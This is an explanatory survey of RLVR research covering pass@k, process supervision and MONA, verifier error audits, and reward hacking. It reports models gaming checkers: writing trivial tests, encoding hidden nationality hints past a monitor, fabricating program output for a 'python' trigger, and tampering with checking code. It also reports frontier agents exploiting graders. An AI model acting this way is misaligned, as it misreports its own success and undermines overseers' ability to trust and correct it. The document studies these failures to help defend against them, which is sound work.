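Developers who combine outcome checks with step checks have to decide whether to reward a good step when the final result is wrong. Posterior GRPO, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it, rewards the quality of the reasoning only if the finished program is correct, so a policy can't earn reward for steps that look good but don't produce a correct program. But when every rollout in a group fails, the group still provides no signal, and that is where step scores would help most. *Plug-and-Play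 Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) instead keeps the reward for a checked intermediate result even if the agent never submits a valid answer. This should suit long tasks, provided the checks are strict enough that a policy can't rely on intermediate rewards alone.

### What a final-answer reward teaches

If training rewards only final answers, the model may learn to solve new problems, or it may only become more reliable on ones it could already solve. Pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of *k* responses, can help distinguish these outcomes. At *k* = 1 it measures reliability, and at large *k* it measures the range of problems the model can solve at all.

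A model's average solve rate can rise while the number of problems it can solve falls. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 80% of the time and B never. Its average solve rate over the two problems rises from 16% to 40%, but it can now solve only one of them.

| Responses per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
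| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Training can easily have this effect. With eight rollouts per group, about 85% of the groups for B contain no correct response and so provide no training signal, while nearly every group for A provides one. The updates for A change weights that B also depends on, and they can eliminate the rare approach that worked for B.

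Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models scored higher at small *k*, but the base models overtook them, usually at tens or hundreds of responses per problem. On one benchmark, Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at *k* = 128. In the team's own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. After training, more problems had a success rate of exactly zero. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 and sampling the trained model at a higher temperature each helped slightly, but neither closed the gap.

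Yue and colleagues also used perplexity, which is suited to measuring how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. On the trained model's responses to two competition problems, the base model's perplexity was at the low end of the range for its own responses, so it was already likely to write such solutions. From this and the pass@k curves, they conclude that current RLVR makes a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it new ones. SFT on solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of problems the model could solve. The rise in pass@16 after reinforcement learning in *EvoLM* doesn't contradict their conclusion about RLVR, since 16 responses may be too few for a base model to catch up.

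The main objection is that a base model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, respectively. These results make luck alone unlikely as a general explanation, but the AIME sample is tiny.

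*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the stricter standard to every response. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), counts a problem as solved only if at least one of the *K* responses has both the right answer and sound reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning in each response several times. The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model's CoT-Pass@K stayed clearly higher on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 responses. The advantage was much smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva.

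Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let *p* be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. The average GRPO advantages then work out as

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

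where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With *p* = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, sound reasoning gets +1.46 on average and unsound reasoning −0.36. An unsound response that happens to reach the right answer still gets +1.69, the same as a sound one. Training favours sound reasoning only because luck is less common than skill. If a bias in the model leads to right answers more often than sound reasoning does, β exceeds α and training reinforces the bias.

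After 400 steps in the same paper, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, so the groups no longer contained the contrast between right and wrong answers that this mechanism depends on. Yet for the median question, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. A final-answer reward can't correct the reasoning behind the rest. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests reasoning by having a separate model predict the answer from it, and reaches the conclusion in its title.

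The weak point in CoT-Pass@K is the judge, a model from the DeepSeek-R1 family that may be biased toward reasoning in the style that RLVR produces, which would put the base model at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues inspected some of the disputed cases by hand and agreed with its verdicts, but they call the reliance on a language model a key limitation. In one of their tests, SFT on responses that the judge had rejected still improved a model, so some of the rejected reasoning was evidently useful. Responses from later in training improved the model more.

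Code gives a cleaner comparison, because a program that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. The two studies, which used different models and training recipes, conflict here. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover as in mathematics, while Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept its lead over its base model on most versions of LiveCodeBench. Lucky guesses can't explain the crossover in code, so RLVR can narrow a model's range. The AceReason result suggests that it doesn't have to, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model. When answers are easy to guess, a developer who compares models by pass@k should also read some of the working.

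### The safety argument for supervising the process

Some researchers want to supervise steps for a different reason. An outcome reward reinforces any route that raises the score, including one that nobody would approve if they understood it. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) illustrates this with a system that gives business advice. Developers could train it on the returns from its past decisions about trades, product launches and hiring, so that it learns whatever looks good in hindsight. Or they could train it to make decisions that a well-informed supervisor judges beforehand to be good.

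Ought, a research non-profit, gives two arguments for checking each step. In the short term, it works for tasks whose outcomes aren't available, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions. In the long term, it helps avoid catastrophes from systems that game their outcome measures. Uesato and colleagues add the case of an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction. The assistant could learn to shift their preferences towards things that are easier to provide. If people instead judge each action when it happens, a later change in what users want doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it.

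Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) show in *MONA* that step rewards alone don't prevent gaming, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all the steps. In one of their experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they were thorough. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get a rating of 0.9, and the code then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. The totals are 1.5 and 1.9, so training reinforces trivial tests. In the actual experiment, the model did learn to write trivial tests. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate tests that it couldn't influence.

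MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training adjusts each step using only the reward for that step, which can include an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later:

$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \cdots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

Here *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward and *r<sup>A</sup>* is the approval. In the example, both kinds of test now earn 0.9 at the first step, so the reward does not favour the trivial ones. With the same ratings as before, the MONA-trained model earned less reward but wrote better code.

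In a second experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary. Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Unlike MONA training, ordinary training led the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries without stating it, so that the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

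The approval must also be independent of what happens next. When the team replaced the overseer's opinion with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task, the hidden hints came back. This is a problem for the easier ways of getting step scores. PRIME, for example, derives them from outcome labels, and developers of agents often have to estimate an action's value from its eventual result. Such scores may help a model learn faster, but they bring back the incentive that process supervision was supposed to remove.

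These experiments used two-step tasks designed to encourage gaming, and the programming model was instructed to write incorrect code at first so that training had something to improve. They demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is in ordinary post-training.

Critics can reply that someone still has to judge the steps, which is laborious and error-prone. Lightman and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of labels for one subject, and accepted labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of test items. Their reward model still missed some subtle mistakes in counting and algebra. *Process Reward Models That Think* reports better results with 1% of those labels, by training a judge that reasons about each step, so the need for labelling is falling. But a policy can learn to game a step judge as well. As Uesato and colleagues point out, written reasoning also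 needn't match the model's internal computation, so a judge could approve every step even if the model reached its answer another way.

MONA doesn't stop a model from gaming a single step, for instance by hard-coding the expected output of each test. It also gives up good strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. Allowing such strategies is safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process feedback elsewhere. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and suggested closer monitoring for reward hacking first.

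## Audits and incidents: checkers that give the wrong verdict

Researchers audit a checker by running it on responses whose correctness they already know and counting its mistakes. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong responses that the checker rewards, and the false-rejection rate is the share of right responses that it refuses. With *r* for the checker's verdict and *r*\* for the truth, the two rates and a common summary of them are

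$$f_{\text{acc}} = \Pr(r=1 \mid r^*=0), \qquad f_{\text{rej}} = \Pr(r=0 \mid r^*=1), \qquad J = 1 - f_{\text{acc}} - f_{\text{rej}}$$

Statisticians call *J* Youden's index, and it equals the chance that a right response earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. A perfect checker has a *J* of 1 and a coin toss has a *J* of 0. If *J* is negative, a wrong response is more likely to earn the reward than a right one.

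Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two checkers on MATH-500. A rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, so its *J* is 0.896. An LLM judge (a language model used as the checker) accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, so its *J* is 0.502. The program's true false-acceptance rate could still be above 0%, because the sample of wrong answers may have been small. If the model under test had solved 400 of the 500 problems, for example, a checker with a true false-acceptance rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of accepting none of the 100 wrong answers.

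### How errors change the training signal

Suppose that a checker's mistakes are random, in the sense that they depend on whether a response is right and on nothing else about it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f_{\text{acc}} + J\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant. The average advantages then follow Wen and colleagues' formulas for sound and unsound reasoning, with *J* in place of α − β. If a share *p* of responses are right, the average advantage is *J*(1 − *p*)/σ for a right response and −*Jp*/σ for a wrong one, where σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards.

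The signal can still become very weak. At a success rate of 5%, a correct response has an average advantage of 4.36 with a perfect checker, 4.11 with the rule-based program and 0.99 with the judge. The judge's *J* is about half the perfect value, but its signal is more than three quarters weaker because its frequent false acceptances also increase σ.

False acceptances make up a larger share of rewarded responses when tasks are hard, as with the programming tests on TACO. Suppose a fairly good checker accepts 2% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones. If 5% of 1,000 attempts are right, the checker rewards 45 of the 50 right responses and 19 of the 950 wrong ones. So 19 of the 64 rewarded responses, or about 30%, are wrong. The table shows this share at other success rates.

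| True success rate | Wrong among rewarded, 2%/10% checker | Wrong among rewarded, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 29% |
| 20% | 8% | 62% |
| 5% | 30% | 88% |
| 1% | 69% | 98% |

Similarly, false rejections make up a larger share of all rejections when tasks are easy. If a model is right 90% of the time, the rule-based program's 10.4% false-rejection rate means that nearly half of the responses it rejects are correct.

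### Audits of three kinds of checker

Programs that match a final answer against a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such programs accepted were right, but the programs accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were right, and had usually been rejected because the answer differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation. Because that figure is a share of the rejections, it depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the checker.

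Many of these mistakes come from a checker's settings rather than its method. One audit rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and tried them on four configurations of widely used checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on about half of them. The audit also found that one checker always accepts an answer that is off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more. The likely cause is a tolerance for small relative errors, which would be harmless for a measured length but wrong for a count.

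The stored answers are sometimes wrong too. Researchers collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, for use as deliberately bad labels, but 16.4% of them were right. Gupta and Joshi also report wrong reference answers for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

Test suites with too few tests make the opposite error and accept incorrect programs. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. For MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the sampled programs that a longer suite rejected. Only about half of those programs proved wrong on inspection, so a stricter suite isn't necessarily more accurate. The same problem appears in tests for repairs to real software, and having a language model write better tests may not solve it. In one audit, 61.9% of the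 tests a model wrote for this purpose wrongly rejected the known correct repair.

LLM judges lean towards accepting, and some accept responses with no content. One study gave judges responses that consisted of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. Judges that choose from a fixed set of verdicts resisted simple tricks better than judges that write out an assessment. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes.

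AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, is one exception. In one test, it accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Its *J* of 0.588 is close to the LLM judge's 0.502 on MATH-500, though the two make nearly opposite mistakes.

Nearly all these audits used a fixed set of responses, while a checker in training scores responses from a policy that keeps changing. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which a judge without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The false-acceptance rate may therefore be higher at the end of training than when it was measured beforehand, though researchers have rarely tested this directly.

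### Random errors in training

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) mathematically analysed training under random errors. They conclude that wrong responses die out when *J* is positive, drift when it is zero and take over when it is negative. When *J* is positive, errors mainly affect how long learning takes. Their experiments on programming tasks with deliberately added errors reproduced the boundary at zero.

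The most detailed experiment compares random checker errors with systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact checker is easy to write for this task, so they could add faults to it and still measure true success. Each run lasted 500 steps and used new problems throughout. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 further problems.

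| Fault added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
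| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The random errors in the first rows did little harm to Qwen and somewhat more to OLMo. Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey also found considerable tolerance of wrong rewards. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of the training questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

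But random errors can do more damage than this. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though *J* was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, reversing 10% of the rewards, chosen response by response, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics with 10% random false acceptances and 20% random false rejections. Its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, while training with correct rewards left it unchanged. So a developer who watches only mathematics scores could miss most of the damage.

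Rad and colleagues' result describes the outcome of training that runs long enough with no constraint on the policy. Real runs have a fixed budget and often a KL penalty, so errors that would otherwise only delay learning can leave the final policy worse. *J* also gives false acceptances and false rejections equal weight, but Gupta and Joshi report that false acceptances reduced accuracy more in Rad and colleagues' experiments. At a *J* of 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors.

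### Errors that a policy can trigger

The results in the last three rows of the table are much worse than those with random errors, and the error rate doesn't explain the difference. Qwen scored 82.2% after training with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random. It scored 0.6% with one that accepted responses containing "python", although few responses contained the word at first. Training made such responses common because each one earned the reward, whether it was right or wrong.

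The two words led to different results because the models answered differently when they used each one. Under the "Certainly" rule, the models opened with that word and then worked out the sum much as before. Eventually almost every response earned the reward, so the advantages shrank to zero and learning stopped. Under the "python" rule, the models wrote what looked like a program and made up its output without running it. Rewarding these responses trained the models to stop doing the arithmetic.

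Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*. It is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here *S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of responses with the trigger and *A*\* is the advantage under correct rewards. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

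| Trigger phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that correlated with good work led to a plateau. A rare phrase that correlated with bad work, "Let me verify", disappeared, but a common one, "reason step by", ruined the model. That phrase came from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. The two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, so a fairly small difference in how often they appeared may have determined whether the result was normal or a total failure.

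A smaller loophole can also do more harm than a larger one. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but the models ended up worse, probably because the one-sided reward pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

Whether a loophole ruins training also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" in these sums, so that loophole had no effect on it. But it collapsed under nearly every tolerance for near misses, probably because it could already produce near misses easily.

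False rejections were much safer, even when they were extreme. One checker rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to insert repeated English words, which confused the detector. Both models recovered most of the performance they had lost, but their answers would not have suited a user who wanted readable English.

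These are artificial faults in one arithmetic task, although Egashira and colleagues got the same pattern with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the result depended on how reliable the loophole was. When the "python" rule applied only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% it was nearly normal.

### Loopholes in ordinary checkers

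Models also exploit unintended loopholes. Helff and colleagues studied inductive logic, in which a model must state the rule behind a set of labelled examples. Their checker tested only whether the answer gave the right labels for those examples. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with RLVR often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In training, the reward and the true score began to diverge at about step 250. A stricter checker, which required the answer to work on structurally identical versions of the problem, prevented this.

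That checker was deterministic, had no learned parts, and read every label correctly, but it tested a consequence of having the rule instead of the rule itself. Similarly, Lean certified the wrong theorem because the statement about twin primes was mistyped.

Judges fail more severely. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock phrase because the judge accepted it. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. The other five didn't, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

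If the policy can change the checking program, it may learn to do that instead of the task. This behaviour can pass from one model to another. In an experiment on a number puzzle, researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained tampering with the checker, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. Two of the six began tampering within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true scores collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the fine-tuning also learned to tamper, but their true scores levelled off.

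Not every weak checker leads to this. Training against MBPP's original tests raised the reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on other problems, and the share of false acceptances didn't grow over 800 steps. Those false acceptances seem to have come from different mistakes, with no single habit that would earn the reward on every problem. Treating a checker's errors as random flips can be reasonable for a test suite like that, but it works very poorly for a judge that favours answers containing a particular phrase.

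### Why the reward curve can't reveal the problem

In all these runs, the researchers knew about the damage only because they had a second, better checker. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that something of the kind is necessary. Let *p* be the share of responses that the checker accepts and *q* the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which they call the hacked share. If the checker never rejects a right response, the true success rate is *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose that training raises *p* from 60% to 70% while *q* rises from 20% to 40%. The reward goes up by 10 points, but true success falls from 48% to 42%. This happens whenever

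$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the success lost as accepted responses shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the success gained from more acceptance overall.

Moya and colleagues identify two reasons why the hacked share grows. First, wrong responses that earn the reward contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are, so the larger their share, the more training reinforces them. Second, an update that favours right responses over rejected ones can favour accepted errors even more. In Egashira and colleagues' task, for example, practice at getting close to the answer would make near misses more likely too. The second effect can also shrink the hacked share, so growth isn't inevitable.

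The proof about detection compares two possible worlds with the same policy, prompts and checker, where every accepted response is right in one world and some are wrong in the other. The training software receives the same verdicts in both, so every quantity it can log, including rewards, probabilities and gradients, has the same distribution. Any alarm based on these quantities must therefore go off equally often in both worlds. For the same reason, no method using only these quantities can guarantee to identify the wrong responses, or to reduce them without also reducing right ones. This includes a KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and the verdicts.

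Anyone who saw a page of empty responses in the record would know that something was wrong, but they would be using knowledge of the task that the verdicts don't contain. The theorem is about monitors that lack such knowledge and are guaranteed to work in every case, so it doesn't rule out one that usually works. It does mean that a rising reward can't count as evidence that the checker is sound.

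Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses for true correctness and using the results to correct the training update. They prove that the correction makes wrong responses that the checker accepts less likely and correct responses more likely, as long as its effect is stronger than that of the faulty reward. In their language-model experiment, reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the fall.

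### Predicting the damage before training

Testing a checker beforehand on responses of known quality may show what kind of trouble to expect. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. An access rule decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. A model has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The true reward combines precision, the share of named features that matter, with recall, the share of a sufficient set that the model named.

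They then built faulty checkers and measured each one's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each checker. The true score was 0.731 before training. Where two scores appear, they come from two runs.

| Checker used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
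| Rewards any sufficient set of features | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards recall only | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Rewards the right decision, ignores the reasons | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4.3% | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 |

The sufficiency checker can't penalise an explanation for naming features that don't matter. If three features matter and the model names those three plus five others, the set is still sufficient and gets the full score, while the exact reward would be about 0.55. So the model learned to name more features. In the first run, the final explanations scored 0.940 on the faulty checker and 0.667 on the exact one.

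The checker that looked only at the decision failed in a different way. Nearly every response had the right decision from the start, so 137 of the 150 steps had no differences in reward to learn from.

Random misreading at 15% did about as much harm as the sufficiency checker, but with ten features that rate affects about 80% of responses, so the result does not necessarily contradict the view that noise is mild. Random misreading also made the reward during training lower than the true score, so a developer would have seen a disappointing number, whereas the reward under the sufficiency checker was close to perfect.

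Arunkumar and colleagues describe the damage as roughly proportional to the selection error times the share of steps that carry any signal. Per unit of this product, checkers that score too generously did 2.3 times as much harm as checkers that score too strictly. The sufficiency checker also did harm in all ten further runs with other software and models, but the harm was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Five attempts to explain the difference failed. The audit is therefore better for ranking checkers than for forecasting a loss. One LLM judge passed the audit with a selection error of 9%, and the model trained with it reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact checker.

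### Remedies and what they cost

If errors are random and the developer can estimate their rates, a change to the update can compensate. One correction from Cai and colleagues needs only the false-rejection rate. It gives each accepted response a weight of *f*<sub>rej</sub> and each rejected one a weight of *f*<sub>rej</sub> − 1. Suppose the checker rejects 20% of right responses and accepts 10% of wrong ones. The weights are then +0.2 and −0.8, and the averages come to

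$$\text{right: } 0.8(0.2) + 0.2(-0.8) = 0, \qquad \text{wrong: } 0.1(0.2) + 0.9(-0.8) = -0.70$$

On average, the weights don't directly change the probability of right responses, but they make wrong ones less likely, with a strength equal to *J*. Since probabilities must add up to 1, this makes right responses more likely. The weights have to replace GRPO's usual advantages, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation would cancel the correction.

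To estimate the rate during training, Cai and colleagues sent about a tenth of the rule's rejections to TinyV, a small language model that looks for wrongly rejected answers. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rule | LLM judge | Rule with appeals | Rule with appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
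| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain rule and took about 8,300 calls to the small model in the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B run. Using a judge for the whole reward was worse than using the rule in every case, and Llama scored lower than it had before training. So replacing a strict rule with a lenient judge can make training worse even if the judge recognises more right answers.

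Appeals without the correction did worse than the plain rule for three of the four models. Gupta and Joshi say the original TinyV study reported gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points from a similar arrangement. The results may differ because that study checked every rejection, while Cai and colleagues checked only a sample and so recovered few of the right answers. The correction failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes, and nobody has tested it against a loophole the policy can exploit.

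Developers have mostly tried to fix loopholes by repairing the checker or its surroundings. The table lists measured effects. The last row comes from Egashira and colleagues, and the others come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a rule first, then a model to the rejections | +2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
| Replace a rule with a much more accurate learned checker | +0.8 points | further model calls |
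| Retrain a judge on known tricks | mean false acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42, with no collapses | a new search still fooled it 9% to 31% of the time |
| Repair the 18 worst test suites in a set | removed about half of the false acceptances | needs an audit of 16 programs per task |
| Restrict what agents can reach in the test environment | exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, task success unchanged | separate work for each environment |
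| Use an exact checker on every tenth step | turned plateaus into delays | collapse needed it on every second step |

Making a checker more accurate often helps less than hoped, since models may learn to exploit the errors that remain. Even with the exact checker, the models in Egashira and colleagues' runs kept using the trigger words and learned to combine them with correct work. Repairing the environment seems better value where it is possible, and one automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 faulty programming tasks for $3.60 in total.

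Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each with one task or a few models. Until there is more evidence, the easiest protection is probably a second check that never contributes to the reward. A developer can run it on a sample of accepted responses throughout training and read some of those responses.

### Cheating in frontier systems

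The models in these experiments were small, and most of the loopholes were simple. The evidence on much stronger systems comes from tests, where a wrong verdict distorts the measurement instead of the training. Gupta and Joshi cite a benchmark in which scripts graded the results of 13 frontier models that used tools. The models exploited the grading at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Comparing success rates on such a test could therefore favour the model that exploits the grading most, unless someone also checks how each model got its results.

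The cheating is hard to detect afterwards. In a study of artificial examples of cheating by coding agents, a language model used as a detector had a macro-F1 score of 0.45, where 1 is perfect. Its score rose to 0.63 when it could compare ten runs at once, but stayed between 0 and 0.4 for cheating that the study classed as semantic. Gupta and Joshi found no study of how checker errors affect the training of agents, so nobody has yet measured how far training would reinforce these exploits.

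## Where verification is practical, task by task

How well an answer can be checked depends heavily on the task. A Sudoku that took an hour to solve takes seconds to check, because the checker only has to confirm that no row, column or box repeats a digit. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei (2025) calls this gap between producing an answer and checking it the asymmetry of verification. Some tasks have no gap, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer means repeating the sum. Other tasks are much harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

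Developers can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests saves someone from reading a program line by line. Someone still has to write the key or the tests, and any mistake they make affects every later verdict. How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce it also depends on what does the checking. An ordinary program can add 900-digit numbers almost instantly, so adding them is a good training task for a language model that has to write out the digits.

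Under Wei's "verifier's law," the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five helpful properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track solution quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. He expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five.

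Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with. Training also needs more than easy verification. On DepthBench, a reward for format and final answer was easy to compute but taught Qwen3-8B almost nothing about requests that needed several calls, because the model hardly ever got one right. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), adds two conditions about the environment. It must let a model start again from the same point and make many attempts.

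For a developer with a particular task in mind, this comes down to five questions:

- Do competent people agree on what counts as a right result?
- Can a machine observe that result?
- How soon after the response can it do so?
- What do an attempt and its check cost?
- What can go wrong without changing the verdict?

A developer can spread compute-heavy checks over more machines, but more machines don't help when results are slow to arrive, because each training step normally waits for rewards on responses from the latest policy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. If each step had waited a day for its results, the run would have taken 28 years.

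| Task | What the checker examines | Cost or delay | What escapes the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with short answers | final answer against a stored one | milliseconds, once somebody has solved the problem | faulty working, lucky guesses |
| Formal proof | every step of the proof | usually seconds to minutes, plus writing the formal statement | whether the statement expresses the intended problem |
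| Programming | behaviour on chosen inputs | seconds to minutes, plus writing tests | bugs on other inputs, code that is hard to maintain |
| Database queries | returned rows against those of a reference query | milliseconds to minutes | wrong queries that happen to return the same rows |
| Function calls | the call, or the state it leaves | milliseconds, with a copy of the software that resets | side effects in fields that nobody compares |
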